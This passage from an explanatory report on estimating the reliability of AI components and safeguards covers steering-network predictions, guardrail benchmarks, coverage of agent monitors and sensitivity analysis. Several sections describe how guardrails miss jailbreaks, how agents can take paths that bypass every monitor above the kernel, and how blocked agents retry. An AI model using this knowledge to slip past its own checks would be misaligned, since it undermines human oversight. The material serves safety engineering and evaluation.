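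The solid finding is that averaging two networks reduced the typical steering error by 27 percent. That doesn't mean 27 percent fewer accidents. A network would have the same typical error as Chauffeur whether it was off by 0.0577 on every image or off by 1 on 19 of the 5,614 images and perfect on the rest. Both would get a success probability of 0.945, although the first would make the car drift slightly in its lane and the second would make it swerve 19 times. Scheerer could have counted the images on which the error was large enough to take the car out of its lane. Choosing that limit also takes judgement, but the result would be the probability of an actual event.

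### How Scheerer tested the predictions

Scheerer wrote down plausibility assertions, which are properties that any sensible prediction should have, instead of comparing the predictions with a working car. Building a system for that comparison would have taken a great deal of effort, and the failures that determine reliability are too rare to measure accurately. One assertion is that a more accurate network must give a more reliable system, with the always-wrong network at the bottom and the perfect one at the top. Another is that if one network outperforms another under some combination of conditions, its system must also perform better under that combination.

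The predictions satisfied all of these assertions, but they were almost certain to. In this study, the system's reliability under any combination of conditions is about 0.98 times the network's success probability, and multiplying by a constant can't change which conditions rank higher. The checks could have revealed a serious bug in the software, but passing them is no evidence that 0.9170 is close to the reliability of a real car.

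Scheerer argues that other researchers had already validated the Palladio reliability tool and the templates, so only their combination needed checking. This is reasonable for those parts, but the sensitivity model, which represents the AI, is new, and its numbers depend on λ.

A more demanding test compared predictions with those of other simulators. It concerned self-adaptive systems, which change their own configuration while running, for example by switching on a blur filter only when the images are blurred. Scheerer wrote a framework called SimExp to predict how well different adaptation strategies would do. SimExp treats the system and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with a choice of action at each step and a numerical reward for the result. It simulates many sequences of steps and adds up the rewards.

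One of the test systems was DeltaIoT, a network of wireless sensors that should lose few data packets and use little energy. DeltaIoT has its own simulator, so Scheerer could run the same three strategies both there and in Scheerer's own simulation. The static strategy never changes anything. The default strategy adjusts the power of each radio link to the quality of its signal, and the quality-based strategy makes changes only when packet loss or energy use crosses a threshold.

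| | DeltaIoT's own simulator | SimExp |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, best to worst | Default, quality-based, static | Default, quality-based, static |
| Packet loss, least to most | Quality-based, static, default | Static, default, quality-based |
| Energy use, in coulombs | About 14 to 23 | About 31 to 34.5 |

DeltaIoT's simulator and SimExp rank the three strategies the same overall, and the packet losses are so close together that their order may not mean much. The energy figures differ enough that a designer with a limit of 25 coulombs would have accepted all three strategies using DeltaIoT's simulator and rejected all three using SimExp. Scheerer attributes the difference to Prism, the program that calculated the energy use for SimExp. To make the overall scores comparable, Scheerer had to give each simulator its own energy scale, 10 to 26 for DeltaIoT's and 30.5 to 34.5 for SimExp.

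Even the ranking was less stable than it appears in the table. When Scheerer extended the DeltaIoT simulation of the quality-based strategy from the table's 96 steps to 500, the strategy's energy use rose to the highest of the three, whereas it had ranked second in SimExp. The two simulators' results agreed again when the thresholds were so extreme that the strategy adapted either as much as possible or hardly at all. They differed at the intermediate threshold, where the strategy's decisions depend on the energy figure that is wrong in SimExp.

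Scheerer also compared SimExp with the performance simulator SimuLizar on a website with two servers, and reports that the results agreed. This is weaker evidence because SimExp got its response times from SimuLizar.

When Scheerer applied SimExp to the steering networks, random variation became a problem. The three strategies were to leave the blur filter off, to switch it at random and to turn it on when an image was blurred. With a perfect steering network the filter can't make any difference, yet SimExp's estimates of the expected reward were 89.3, 85.2 and 86.3. Chauffeur and Rambo differed by only about 1 under the same strategy, so noise of this size could easily hide which was better. Under random switching, Chauffeur scored higher than Rambo, contrary to the plausibility assertion. Scheerer then drew more samples for this pair, and the expected order appeared. More samples are the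 right remedy for noise, but Scheerer repeated only the comparison that had contradicted the assertion, which makes the final agreement less convincing.

In another example, a robot arm working next to a person, the best strategy depended on what the designer chose to reward. The arm could filter noisy images or switch to a more robust but slower network. There was too little data to test the networks, so Scheerer made up their sensitivity models, and deliberately made both safeguards slow the robot down. When only reliability counted, choosing safeguards at random did best, apparently because this strategy used them more often. When response time also counted, using no safeguards did best.

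### Making the component fail on purpose

Designers can make an AI component fail on purpose in a simulation to see whether the rest of the system can handle the failure. This method, called fault injection, doesn't require knowing how often the component fails. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands used the same idea with real people.

*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to compare architectures for automated cars. It focuses mainly on what car engineers call functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken but a function is not good enough for the situation. An example is a perception system that doesn't recognise a half-hidden pedestrian. In an analysis of test drives that the paper cites, insufficiencies caused 69 percent of disengagements of automated driving, and faults caused 14 percent.

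The simplest safeguard in their survey checks each planned manoeuvre against what the car's perception system detects. It can catch bad planning, but it will miss any pedestrian the perception system misses. Giving the check a separate perception system solves this problem, but the car then makes an emergency stop when the second system detects an obstacle that isn't there, which is unsafe in the fast lane of a motorway. Directly comparing the two systems' outputs catches more errors, but it also stops the car for many harmless differences.

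The Safety Shell gives the car several complete driving systems, each with its own perception and planning, and a component that chooses between them. If one system's plan looks dangerous, the car can often continue under another instead of stopping. In the simulations, this design was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept automated driving available more of the time. Scheerer's steering study doesn't measure availability. In its model, a filter or redundant network can only succeed or fail, so the model can't represent a safeguard that prevents accidents by constantly stopping the car.

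Every result from fault injection is conditional on the injected fault. Suppose a safeguard prevents 90 percent of the accidents that would follow from a missed pedestrian and 20 percent of those that would follow from a misread lane marking. If the two errors would cause equally many accidents without the safeguard, it prevents 55 percent overall (a risk ratio of 0.45). If missed pedestrians would cause only a tenth of the accidents, it prevents 27 percent (a risk ratio of 0.73). The designer cannot learn from the simulation which mix is right. A ranking of two architectures holds for every mix of faults only if one does at least as well as the other on each kind of fault.

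The fault also has to be one that someone thought of. Hanselaar and colleagues point to a published study whose first figure shows its improved pedestrian detector missing a partly hidden pedestrian. They expect unknown insufficiencies to remain after any affordable period of development, because rare situations are so numerous that together they make up a significant part of daily driving. They propose having different driving systems cross-check their results on the road, and continuing to monitor safety after release.

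### Can anyone model the surroundings of a language-model agent?

The conditions a coding agent faces are harder to list than blur and brightness, because it has to deal with whatever files, web pages and error messages it comes across. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that some established safety methods can't cope with this. One is shielding, in which a program corrects or blocks actions that could lead a learning agent into an unsafe state. Shielding relies on a Markov decision process that gives the probability of each action leading to danger, which they call "an assumption LLM agent environments structurally violate". SimExp relies on the same kind of model, so the objection also applies to it. They add that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures at design time.

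The sensitivity model has similar problems. Someone has to choose its conditions, and obvious choices for a coding agent, such as the programming language or session length, may have little to do with why it deletes a repository. An attacker who hides instructions in a file chooses the conditions under which the agent will fail, so past frequencies are a poor guide to the weights. The safeguard also changes which inputs the agent receives, since a blocked agent may try something else. A steering network's errors change its inputs too, because a car that steers wrongly gets a different view of the road, but Scheerer's tests did not capture this effect because they used a fixed set of images.

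A designer may not need to model the agent's surroundings, because the risk ratio for the two checks depends only on the coverage and the miss probabilities. Estimating these still requires a realistic sample of harmful actions, including those an agent attempts after being blocked, but getting that sample is easier than describing every file and web page the agent might read.

Designers can also restrict the agent's environment. An agent that works on a disposable copy of the code, with no network access and only five permitted tools, can encounter and cause far fewer kinds of problems. Bensalem and colleagues include this idea in their proposal, which has three layers of checks. The first compares the agent's plan with the user's intentions and the rules, before the agent has observed its environment. The second checks that the system is approved to act in the current situation. The third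 monitors the agent's actions as they happen. Each layer has a contract under which its guarantee holds with at least a certain probability if its assumptions hold.

They also use these contracts to compute a probability for the system from the probabilities for its parts, multiplying conditional probabilities as along a path in an event tree. If the designer knows only the separate probabilities, adding the failure probabilities still gives a worst case for the system. For example, layers that hold with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 all hold with a probability of at least 1 − (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03) = 0.94, however their failures are related. For three layers at 0.6, the lower bound is −0.2, which is uninformative.

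Bensalem and colleagues list how to obtain the 0.99 as an open problem, because the steps in an agent's log depend on each other and standard statistical methods assume they are independent. They also have no settled way to keep the contracts valid when conditions drift after release. Their objection to modelling the environment is sound, but their alternative, like Scheerer's method, lacks trustworthy numbers for the parts.

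Some researchers learn the model from records instead of specifying it in advance. Bensalem and colleagues mention Pro2Guard, which fits a Markov chain to an agent's behaviour and uses it to estimate the risk of what the agent is about to do, with statistical bounds on the error. This partly answers the objection, since nobody has to know the probabilities beforehand. It helps less at design time, because the new agent has no records yet, and an older agent whose records are available may fail in different ways.

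The objection is therefore strongest against absolute predictions. A comparison of two safeguards on a defined set of harmful actions can still be valid, but it is less secure than in the steering study, where the averaged pair won under all six combinations of conditions. Nobody can list every condition a coding agent might face, so a checker that wins under every tested condition may still do worse under one that nobody thought to include.

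## Where could the missing failure parameters come from?

The risk ratio for the two checks depends on c and the miss probabilities m1 and m2, and an absolute rate also requires h. The miss probabilities are the easiest to measure, because testers can plant as many harmful actions as they like. If check 1 misses 10 percent of them, a test with 400 planted actions will usually estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points. An agent that attempts 0.001 harmful actions per task would need about 400,000 tasks to produce that many on its own, so h is much harder to estimate than the miss probabilities. The same is true of c, because it depends on the routes that real harmful actions take.

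### Tests without failures

If a test produces no failures at all, the obvious estimate of the failure rate is zero, which is too optimistic. The rule of three gives an upper bound instead. Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, and the bound is the value of p at which a clean result would be only 5 percent likely:

1. Set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
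2. Take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

A test that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the rate were above that bound, a clean result would have been less than 5 percent likely. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the bound for eight public sets of harmful prompts for language models. It is 0.57 percent if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, and 0.14 percent if it gives none to 2,100, the size of the largest set. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 73 percent chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take about 3,000 prompts. For a model that fails once in 100 prompts, 299 are enough, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large.

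The rule depends on the trials being independent. If 3,000 test prompts are 300 ideas with ten wordings each, and the model responds to all ten the same way, then n is 300 and the bound is 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. This can make developers' published results hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined evaluations in which developers reported zero or close to it. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Google's Gemini report counted a challenge as a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts at it succeeded. Neither gives a designer a usable n. A bare "0 percent" is even harder to interpret, because it could be 4 in 1,000 rounded down.

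The test inputs must also resemble the inputs in real use, but attackers deliberately choose inputs that differ from the tests. If a random attack gets past a check with probability 0.001, someone who can try 3,000 attacks has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns something from each block will need fewer attempts. The rule of three therefore suits accidents, such as an agent misreading an instruction, much better than deliberate attacks.

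Tests can also help estimate the chance of meeting a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. If 12 kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 3,000 sessions, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next session shows a completely new kind is 12 in 3,000, or 0.4 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that remains valid no matter when the tester stops. The researchers tried it on 4,961 coding sessions already sorted by type of failure, so they could compare the bound with the true figure. Such a bound is a partial exception to the rule that no calculation covers failures nobody thought of, but it holds only while new sessions come from the same population as the tested ones.

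### Adding what the engineers already believe

Saying that p is below 3/n with 95 percent probability requires a prior, which is a view of how likely each value of p was before the test. The rule of three doesn't use a prior, so it doesn't support that statement. Bayesian statistics combines a prior with the test results, but few engineers could justify a complete prior for a new safeguard. They can more easily defend a single claim, such as being 90 percent confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001, an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018).

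Conservative Bayesian inference starts from such a claim and, out of all the priors that agree with it, uses the one that gives the least favorable answer. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) sets it out with three symbols. The engineers have confidence θ that p is at most ε, an ambitious goal, and they want to show that p is at most b, a looser requirement. In the worst case, p is exactly ε with probability θ and otherwise lies just above b, where an unacceptable system is most likely to pass the test. After n trials without failure, the confidence that p is at most b is at least

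θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

With ε = 0.0001 and b = 0.001, the number of clean trials needed for 95 percent confidence depends heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence θ | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 830 |
| 0.5 | 3,270 |
| 0.1 | 5,710 |

Engineers who start out 90 percent confident need about a quarter of the trials that the rule of three requires, while those who start at 50 percent need slightly more than the rule requires. As engineers specify more of the prior, the cautious answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

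The formula above assumes independent trials, although later versions of the method, including the one in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), relax this. A bigger difficulty for AI is obtaining θ. Engineers may well be 90 percent confident in a short program that blocks all writes outside the project folder after reading its code. They can't do the same for a language model that judges commands, as Bloomfield and Rushby argue. The method is therefore most useful for the simplest safeguards. It is also of little use for a check that misses 10 percent of harmful actions, since any reasonable test of that check will produce failures to count.

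### Published tests of guardrails

A designer who can't test a safeguard might look up its miss probability. Researchers have published many tests of guardrails, safeguards that screen what an AI model receives or does, but the same guardrail gets very different scores on different tests.

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a checker of the same name for the shell commands that coding agents run. The checker scores each command with fixed rules and refers borderline cases to a language model. The main test set has 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. The paper also uses three outside collections: disguised versions of dangerous commands, published exploits for known software flaws, and ways of misusing ordinary system tools. It doesn't state detection rates for the exploits or the tool misuse, but readers can calculate them from the combined scores.

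| Collection | Miss probability | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 0.24 | 0.9% |
| Disguised commands | 0.09 | 11.6% |
| Published exploits | 0.46 | 8.1% |
| Misused system tools | 0.41 | 13.0% |

The miss probability varies by a factor of five, and a designer who used these figures for m1 in the running example would get risk ratios from 0.067 to 0.138. The false alarm rate varies even more. If 1 percent of an agent's commands are dangerous, then out of every 10,000 commands CARE would wrongly block about 90 harmless ones at the main set's rate and about 1,290 at the highest rate. This is partly because the safe commands paired with the outside collections included some that Liu and colleagues had picked because they look dangerous. An agent doing routine work would probably cause fewer false alarms than that.

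Designers can sometimes adjust a published rate to their own situation. On the main test set, CARE caught 92 percent of the commands that expose passwords and other credentials, but only 62.5 percent of those that reach outside the agent's workspace. Someone who expects mostly credential leaks could give the first rate more weight and get a miss probability well below 0.24. But the rates for some types of command come from very few examples. CARE caught four of the five commands that download and run a program, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 38 to 96 percent.

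Whether CARE works better with its language model or with rules alone depends on the test. On the main set, adding the language model halved the false alarm rate from 1.8 to 0.9 percent without changing the detection rate. Liu and colleagues then had a language model write 600 attack commands and ran them in a sandbox. Without a guard, 74.8 percent succeeded. The rules alone reduced this to 37.3 percent (a risk ratio of 0.50), while the full version reduced it only to 52.5 percent (0.70), because the model approved commands that the rules had flagged. The same language model wrote the attacks and judged them, which may be why it approved those commands.

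This experiment also shows that blocking an attack does not always prevent harm. The full version blocked 232 of the 600 commands, but 98 of those would have failed anyway, so the number that succeeded fell by only 134, from 449 to 315.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, measured guardrail bypass and harm separately for simulated household robots. They used five kinds of attack to disguise 300 dangerous instructions, such as ones that would start a fire. The bypass rate is the share of attempts in which the guardrail never intervened, and the hazard success rate is the share in which the harm happened. With no guardrail, the harm happened in 47.7 percent of attempts.

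| Guardrail | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% | 0.74 |
| RoboGuard | 82.1% | 23.9% | 0.50 |
| MADRA | 22.1% | 13.4% | 0.28 |
| RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% | 0.12 |

AgentSpec and RoboGuard have almost the same bypass rate, but RoboGuard prevents about twice as much harm. Wang and colleagues attribute this to RoboGuard's ability to make the robot revise its plan. A designer who used RoboGuard's bypass rate as its miss probability would predict a risk ratio of 0.82, but the measured ratio is 0.50. RoboSafe performs far better than the others on safety, but it also blocked 91 percent of safe instructions, and the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 65 to 11 percent.

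The ranking of guardrails also depends on the attack. When the attacker rewrote instructions in innocent-sounding language, a text-only version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision classifier missed 67 percent of them, and a similar classifier called EMBGuard missed 35 percent. Against RoboPAIR, in which a second language model keeps refining the request, Llama Guard missed 15 percent and EMBGuard missed 65 percent. An average over the five attacks weights them equally, but real attackers have no reason to use them equally often.

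Detection rates also leave out timing. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail with 847 pattern-matching rules on records of coding agents that had gone wrong. The guardrail raised an alert in 86 percent of the records, which suggests a miss probability of 0.14. But only 23 percent of those alerts came within three steps after the agent's first harmful step, no better than random timing, and most came before the agent had done anything wrong. If only timely alerts count, the miss probability is about 0.80. If every alert stops the agent, the early alerts prevent harm too, but a guardrail that reacts to harmless steps will also stop many agents that would never have caused harm. A designer therefore has to know what happens after an alert before using a published detection rate.

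### Measuring coverage

In all of these tests, the guardrail receives every action or instruction, so they don't measure c. In November 2026, Toyoda, Leung and U published *guardscope*, which describes a way to measure which of an agent's actions a safeguard gets to examine. It lists 15 paths by which an agent can affect the world, including tool calls over the network, direct network connections and processes that keep running in the background. It also describes eight arrangements of safeguards. One has no safeguard, and the others range from a gateway between the agent and its tools to monitoring in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

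The method has two stages. The first predicts from a safeguard's source code which paths the safeguard can examine, so it is useful before deployment. In the second, an agent carries out 15 fixed actions while a separate sensor in the kernel records what happens. Comparing the sensor's record with the safeguard's log shows whether the safeguard checked each action, the action bypassed it, or something else, such as a network block, prevented the action.

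One arrangement combined a gateway with the agent's own permission checks. It examined all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting processes and reading credentials. ActPlane, a kernel-level safeguard, examined seven of those eight actions, missing one network message, but none of the tool calls. Together they would cover 14 of the 15 actions, whereas adding a second safeguard in the same position would have left the gaps where they were. According to Toyoda and colleagues, five of the 15 paths bypass every arrangement that works above the kernel.

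The designer can't use these results directly as c, because seven out of 15 is a share of test actions and c is a share of *harmful* actions. The designer also needs to know how often harmful actions take each path. If 95 percent of them are tool calls, the gateway arrangement has a coverage of about 0.95. If half are scripts that write files directly, its coverage is about 0.5. The test actions used only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 come from analysis of the designs. Users also affect coverage, as in the Claude Code sessions that skip the permission checks.

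A safeguard with higher coverage may also have a higher miss probability. A safeguard in the kernel can observe which file a process opened but not which tool or session was responsible, so it has less information for judging whether the action was harmful. Toyoda and colleagues did not measure how good the decisions were. They count an action as checked if the safeguard examined it, even if the safeguard then wrongly let it through.

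### Records of past use

Operating records can supply the failure rate of a system that has already run for a long time. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) lists how much failure-free operation is needed to rely on such records, from 3 million hours for the lowest of the four levels in a widely used industrial safety standard to 300 million hours for the highest. By the rule of three, 300 million hours without a failure gives an upper bound of one failure per 100 million hours, at 95% confidence. A fleet of 10,000 machines would have to run continuously for more than three years to accumulate 300 million hours.

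The records must also come from similar systems in similar surroundings. AI developers often replace a model within months, and it is rarely obvious how much of the old model's record applies to the new one. Developers can update the evidence by replaying old conversations with the new model. Old records may be more useful for estimating c, because the routes that actions can take depend on both the model and the software around it.

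### Asking experts

No tests or records exist for some parameters, such as how many criminals will attack a new product, so analysts ask experts to estimate them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a procedure for this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They developed it for cyberattacks, and the nine cyber-risk models mentioned earlier are also based on it.

Researchers first break a scenario into parts that experts could plausibly estimate, such as the probability that each step of an attack succeeds and the damage if every step succeeds. Each expert estimates the parts independently, discusses the answers with the group, and then revises their own estimates. For every part, they give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Asking for all four is meant to reduce overconfidence.

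The analysts then fit a probability distribution to each answer. They use a Beta distribution for probabilities, since it can't go below 0 or above 1, and a related distribution called PERT for quantities such as dollars. Suppose an expert's best guess for a check's miss probability is 0.1, and the expert is 85 percent sure the true value lies between 0.05 and 0.25. A Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 19 fits this closely, with its peak at 0.1 and 84 percent of its probability inside the range. Its average is 0.136, because the range extends further above the best guess than below it. Using the best guess alone would underestimate the expected number of misses by about a quarter.

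A Monte Carlo simulation combines the parts, and each run takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert. This avoids mixing incompatible views. For example, one expert might expect 10 skilled attackers who each succeed half the time, while another expects 1,000 amateurs who succeed once in 200 attempts. If each attacker tries once, both experts predict five successful attacks. Averaging their inputs first would give 505 attackers with a 25.25 percent success rate, or about 128 successful attacks, far more than either expert predicts.

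Breaking up the problem gives experts narrower questions, which are easier to answer than "how much damage will this cause?", and makes it clearer what each expert has in mind. It also lets reviewers challenge individual numbers. Murray and colleagues tested this by secretly altering three of the twelve probabilities they gave an expert to review, and the expert objected to all three. But this was only one expert, and noticing planted errors doesn't show that the other nine numbers were right. The procedure also takes each expert up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario, so the team tried using language models in place of experts. The models' answers matched the human experts' to some extent on trends and reasons.

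The main objection is that experts can agree on every input and still disagree about the result. Suppose two engineers accept all the values in the running example, h = 0.001, c = 0.95, m1 = 0.1 and m2 = 0.2, but one thinks that an agent gives up when a check blocks it and the other thinks that it tries again half the time. They would expect risk ratios of 0.069 and 0.129 respectively, but a questionnaire about the four inputs would not reveal their disagreement. The analyst would settle it by deciding whether to include retries, without anyone noticing.

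The same can happen with attackers. If attacks become more profitable, more people will attempt them, and their targets will spend more on defence. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, and that splitting a scenario into explicit steps will miss some routes that an expert judging the whole would have allowed for. They defend the steps on the grounds that experts who give only an overall figure may each be imagining a different scenario. That is a fair point, but researchers should ask for the overall figure as well, before showing the experts what the model predicts. If the experts expect ten times as much harm as their own inputs imply, the model has probably left out something they consider important.

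## Which of the unknown parameters decide the answer?

Few designers have the resources to measure every parameter well, and some parameters barely affect the result. Analysts use sensitivity analysis to find the ones that matter. They vary the uncertain parameters of an architecture model and record how much its result changes.

Suppose the designer of the two-check system keeps coverage c = 0.95, m1 = 0.1 and m2 = 0.2 as best guesses, which give a risk ratio of 1 − c(1 − m1·m2) = 0.069. But the designer considers any c from 0.90 to 0.99, m1 from 0.05 to 0.3 and m2 from 0.1 to 0.5 plausible.

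### One parameter at a time

The simplest method is to move one parameter from the bottom of its range to the top while holding the others at their best estimates.

| Parameter | Range | Risk ratio at the bottom | Risk ratio at the top | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, c | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.1180 | 0.0298 | 0.0882 |
| Miss probability of check 1, m1 | 0.05 to 0.3 | 0.0595 | 0.1070 | 0.0475 |
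| Miss probability of check 2, m2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.0595 | 0.0975 | 0.0380 |

Coverage has the largest effect even though it has the narrowest range. An action that bypasses both checks does harm however good the checks are, but if only one check misses an action, the other may still catch it.

This ranking applies only to the risk ratio. The rate of attempted harmful actions, h, has no effect on that ratio, so its swing is zero. But if the designer is predicting the number of harmful actions per task and thinks h lies between 0.0001 and 0.01, h changes the result by a factor of 100, while coverage changes it by a factor of only four. A designer therefore has to decide what to predict before ranking the parameters.

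### Derivatives and Birnbaum importance

A partial derivative is the rate at which a result changes when one parameter changes and the others stay fixed. With R for the risk ratio, the three derivatives at the best guesses are:

- for coverage, −(1 − m1·m2) = −0.98;
- for check 1, c·m2 = 0.19;
- for check 2, c·m1 = 0.095.

Raising coverage by one percentage point therefore lowers R by 0.0098, about five times as much as lowering m1 by one point. But the designer is much less sure of m1 than of coverage. Multiplying each derivative by the width of its parameter's range accounts for this and gives 0.98 × 0.09 = 0.0882 for coverage, 0.19 × 0.25 = 0.0475 for m1 and 0.095 × 0.4 = 0.038 for m2. These products equal the swings in the table because R is linear in each of the three parameters. Coverage still has the largest effect, but it is now less than twice that of m1 instead of about five times.

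Reliability engineers call the derivative of a system's reliability with respect to a component's reliability the component's Birnbaum importance. Rausand's *Component Importance* gives an easier way to compute it, which is to take the system's reliability when the component is certain to function and subtract the system's reliability when the component is certain to fail. If check 1 caught everything, R would be 0.05, and if it caught nothing, R would be 0.24. The difference is 0.19, the same as the derivative. This is also the probability that a harmful action reaches the checks and would get past check 2, so that only check 1 can stop it.

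When two components back each other up, this measure ranks the better one higher. A one-point improvement in check 1, the better check, lowers R twice as much as a one-point improvement in check 2, because check 1 has the weaker backup. But check 2 has more room to improve, so making either check perfect would lower R by the same 0.019, which Rausand calls the improvement potential. Full coverage would lower R by 0.049. A designer can use the improvement potential to decide what to improve, but the swing is a better guide to what to measure.

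A derivative describes the model only near the point where the analyst computed it. Suppose a blocked agent tries again with probability r. The chance of eventual harm is then R / (1 − (1 − R)r). The derivative at r = 0 is 0.064, so a straight-line forecast for r = 0.8 is 0.12. The formula gives 0.27, because each retry can lead to another.

### Parameters that act together

Moving one parameter at a time also misses interactions. If m1 alone rises to 0.3, R goes up by 0.038, and if m2 alone rises to 0.5, R goes up by 0.0285. If both rise, R goes up by 0.1235, nearly twice the sum of the separate increases, because each check matters more when the other is worse.

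One-at-a-time analysis is nevertheless common. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) found that 16 of 65 engineering papers varied one parameter at a time and 38 used a global method. In economics and finance, 8 of 18 papers varied one parameter at a time and 5 used a global method. Most of the models were nonlinear, including 51 of the engineering models, so results near one point could easily mislead.

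*Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) distinguishes local analysis, which examines a model around a single point, from global analysis, which examines it throughout the "box" formed by the ranges of all the parameters.

The Morris method, from *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, is a cheap way of exploring the box. It repeats the one-at-a-time analysis from several random starting points:

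1. Rescale every parameter so that its range runs from 0 to 1, and choose a random point in the box.
2. Move one parameter by a fixed step Δ, and divide the change in the result by Δ. This gives the parameter's elementary effect at that point.
3. Do the same for each of the other parameters.
4. Start again from a new random point, usually 4 to 10 times in all.

The analyst then computes two numbers for each parameter. The average size of its elementary effects, μ*, measures its influence. Their standard deviation, σ, measures how much that influence varies across the parameter space. If σ is large compared with μ*, this suggests that the parameter interacts with others or has a nonlinear effect, but σ can't be used to tell which.

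Sobol indices are more precise. They divide the variance of the result among the parameters. The first-order index of parameter X for result Y is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

To get the numerator, the analyst fixes X, averages Y over all the other parameters, and measures how much this average varies as X changes. The index, S, is the share of Y's variance that would disappear, on average, if the exact value of X were known. The total index, T, also includes every interaction involving X. The difference between T and S measures the influence of those interactions (*A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings*, 2025).

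Two parameters can have small first-order indices and still have a large effect together. Sobol′ gives the example of two chemical elements that do little separately but form an important compound. If the first-order indices add up to much less than 1, ranking parameters by these indices alone is not enough.

The two-check formula is simple enough that all these measures can be calculated exactly. The results below assume that each parameter varies independently and is equally likely to take any value in its range.

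| Parameter | μ* | σ | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.085 | 0.003 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| m1 | 0.071 | 0.027 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| m2 | 0.066 | 0.027 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Coverage again matters most, but its lead is smaller than in the one-at-a-time analysis. The best guesses for m1 and m2 are near the bottom of their ranges, where each check matters less because the other works well. Over the full ranges, the other check is usually worse, so each check matters more. The interaction between the checks accounts for about 4 percent of the variance, while coverage hardly interacts with the other parameters.

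### What to measure first

Rausand recommends starting with rough estimates of all the parameters, computing their importance, and then spending most of the time on getting good data for the important ones. For the two-check system, the designer should probably start with a test that uses planted harmful actions, even though coverage is the most influential single parameter. A single test of this kind can measure both checks, and m1 and m2 together account for 58 percent of the variance, compared with 42 percent for coverage. The test also takes far fewer resources than measuring coverage.

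In *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction*, Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of reasoning into a tool called VERACITY, which checks whether a system modelled as a Markov chain with uncertain transition probabilities meets a requirement. For example, a web server might have to handle at least 92 percent of requests successfully. If early tests give a 99 percent confidence interval of 76 to 98 percent, they don't establish whether the server passes. VERACITY then chooses which components to test next, based partly on how sensitive the result is to each one and how much each test costs. It recomputes the interval after every round until 92 percent falls outside it. Alasmari and colleagues report that this was more efficient than testing all components equally on two systems, a remote-care service for patients and an online shop.

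Sensitivity analysis of larger models can take a lot of computing time. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, estimate that it can take 10,000 model evaluations to estimate one parameter's Sobol index to within 10 percent. The power-steering simulation by Nagy and colleagues needed 21 seconds for each reliability estimate, so 10,000 estimates would take more than two days. The Morris method with five starting points and eight parameters needs 45 evaluations, or 16 minutes. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes the usual compromise, in which analysts use Morris to find the influential parameters and then compute Sobol indices.

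Iooss and Lemaître use a model of a river and a dyke, with eight uncertain inputs, to illustrate the choice of method. Using the Morris method, they found that three of the inputs, including the river's width, had no influence, so they fixed those and studied the other five. They then fitted a straight-line model to 100 runs to measure how each input affected the yearly cost. In that model, the height of the dyke explained none of the variation in cost, although they had found it to be one of the strongest influences using the Morris method. This is probably because extra height reduces the cost up to 8 metres, after which the dyke becomes more expensive to build, so a straight line through the data is nearly flat. An analyst who had used only the straight-line model would have dropped dyke height, which was the only input the engineers could choose.

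### Break-even values

Often the designer only needs to choose between two designs, which doesn't require an accurate risk ratio for either. Suppose the designer could spend the money for check 2 on closing uncovered routes instead, producing a one-check design with a coverage of 0.99 and the same m1 of 0.1. Its risk ratio is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.109, compared with 0.069 for the two-check design.

The comparison depends on the estimate of 0.95 for the two-check design's coverage, which the designer may be unable to defend. Break-even analysis asks how low that coverage could be before the choice changed. The two-check design is better as long as

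1 − 0.98c < 0.109

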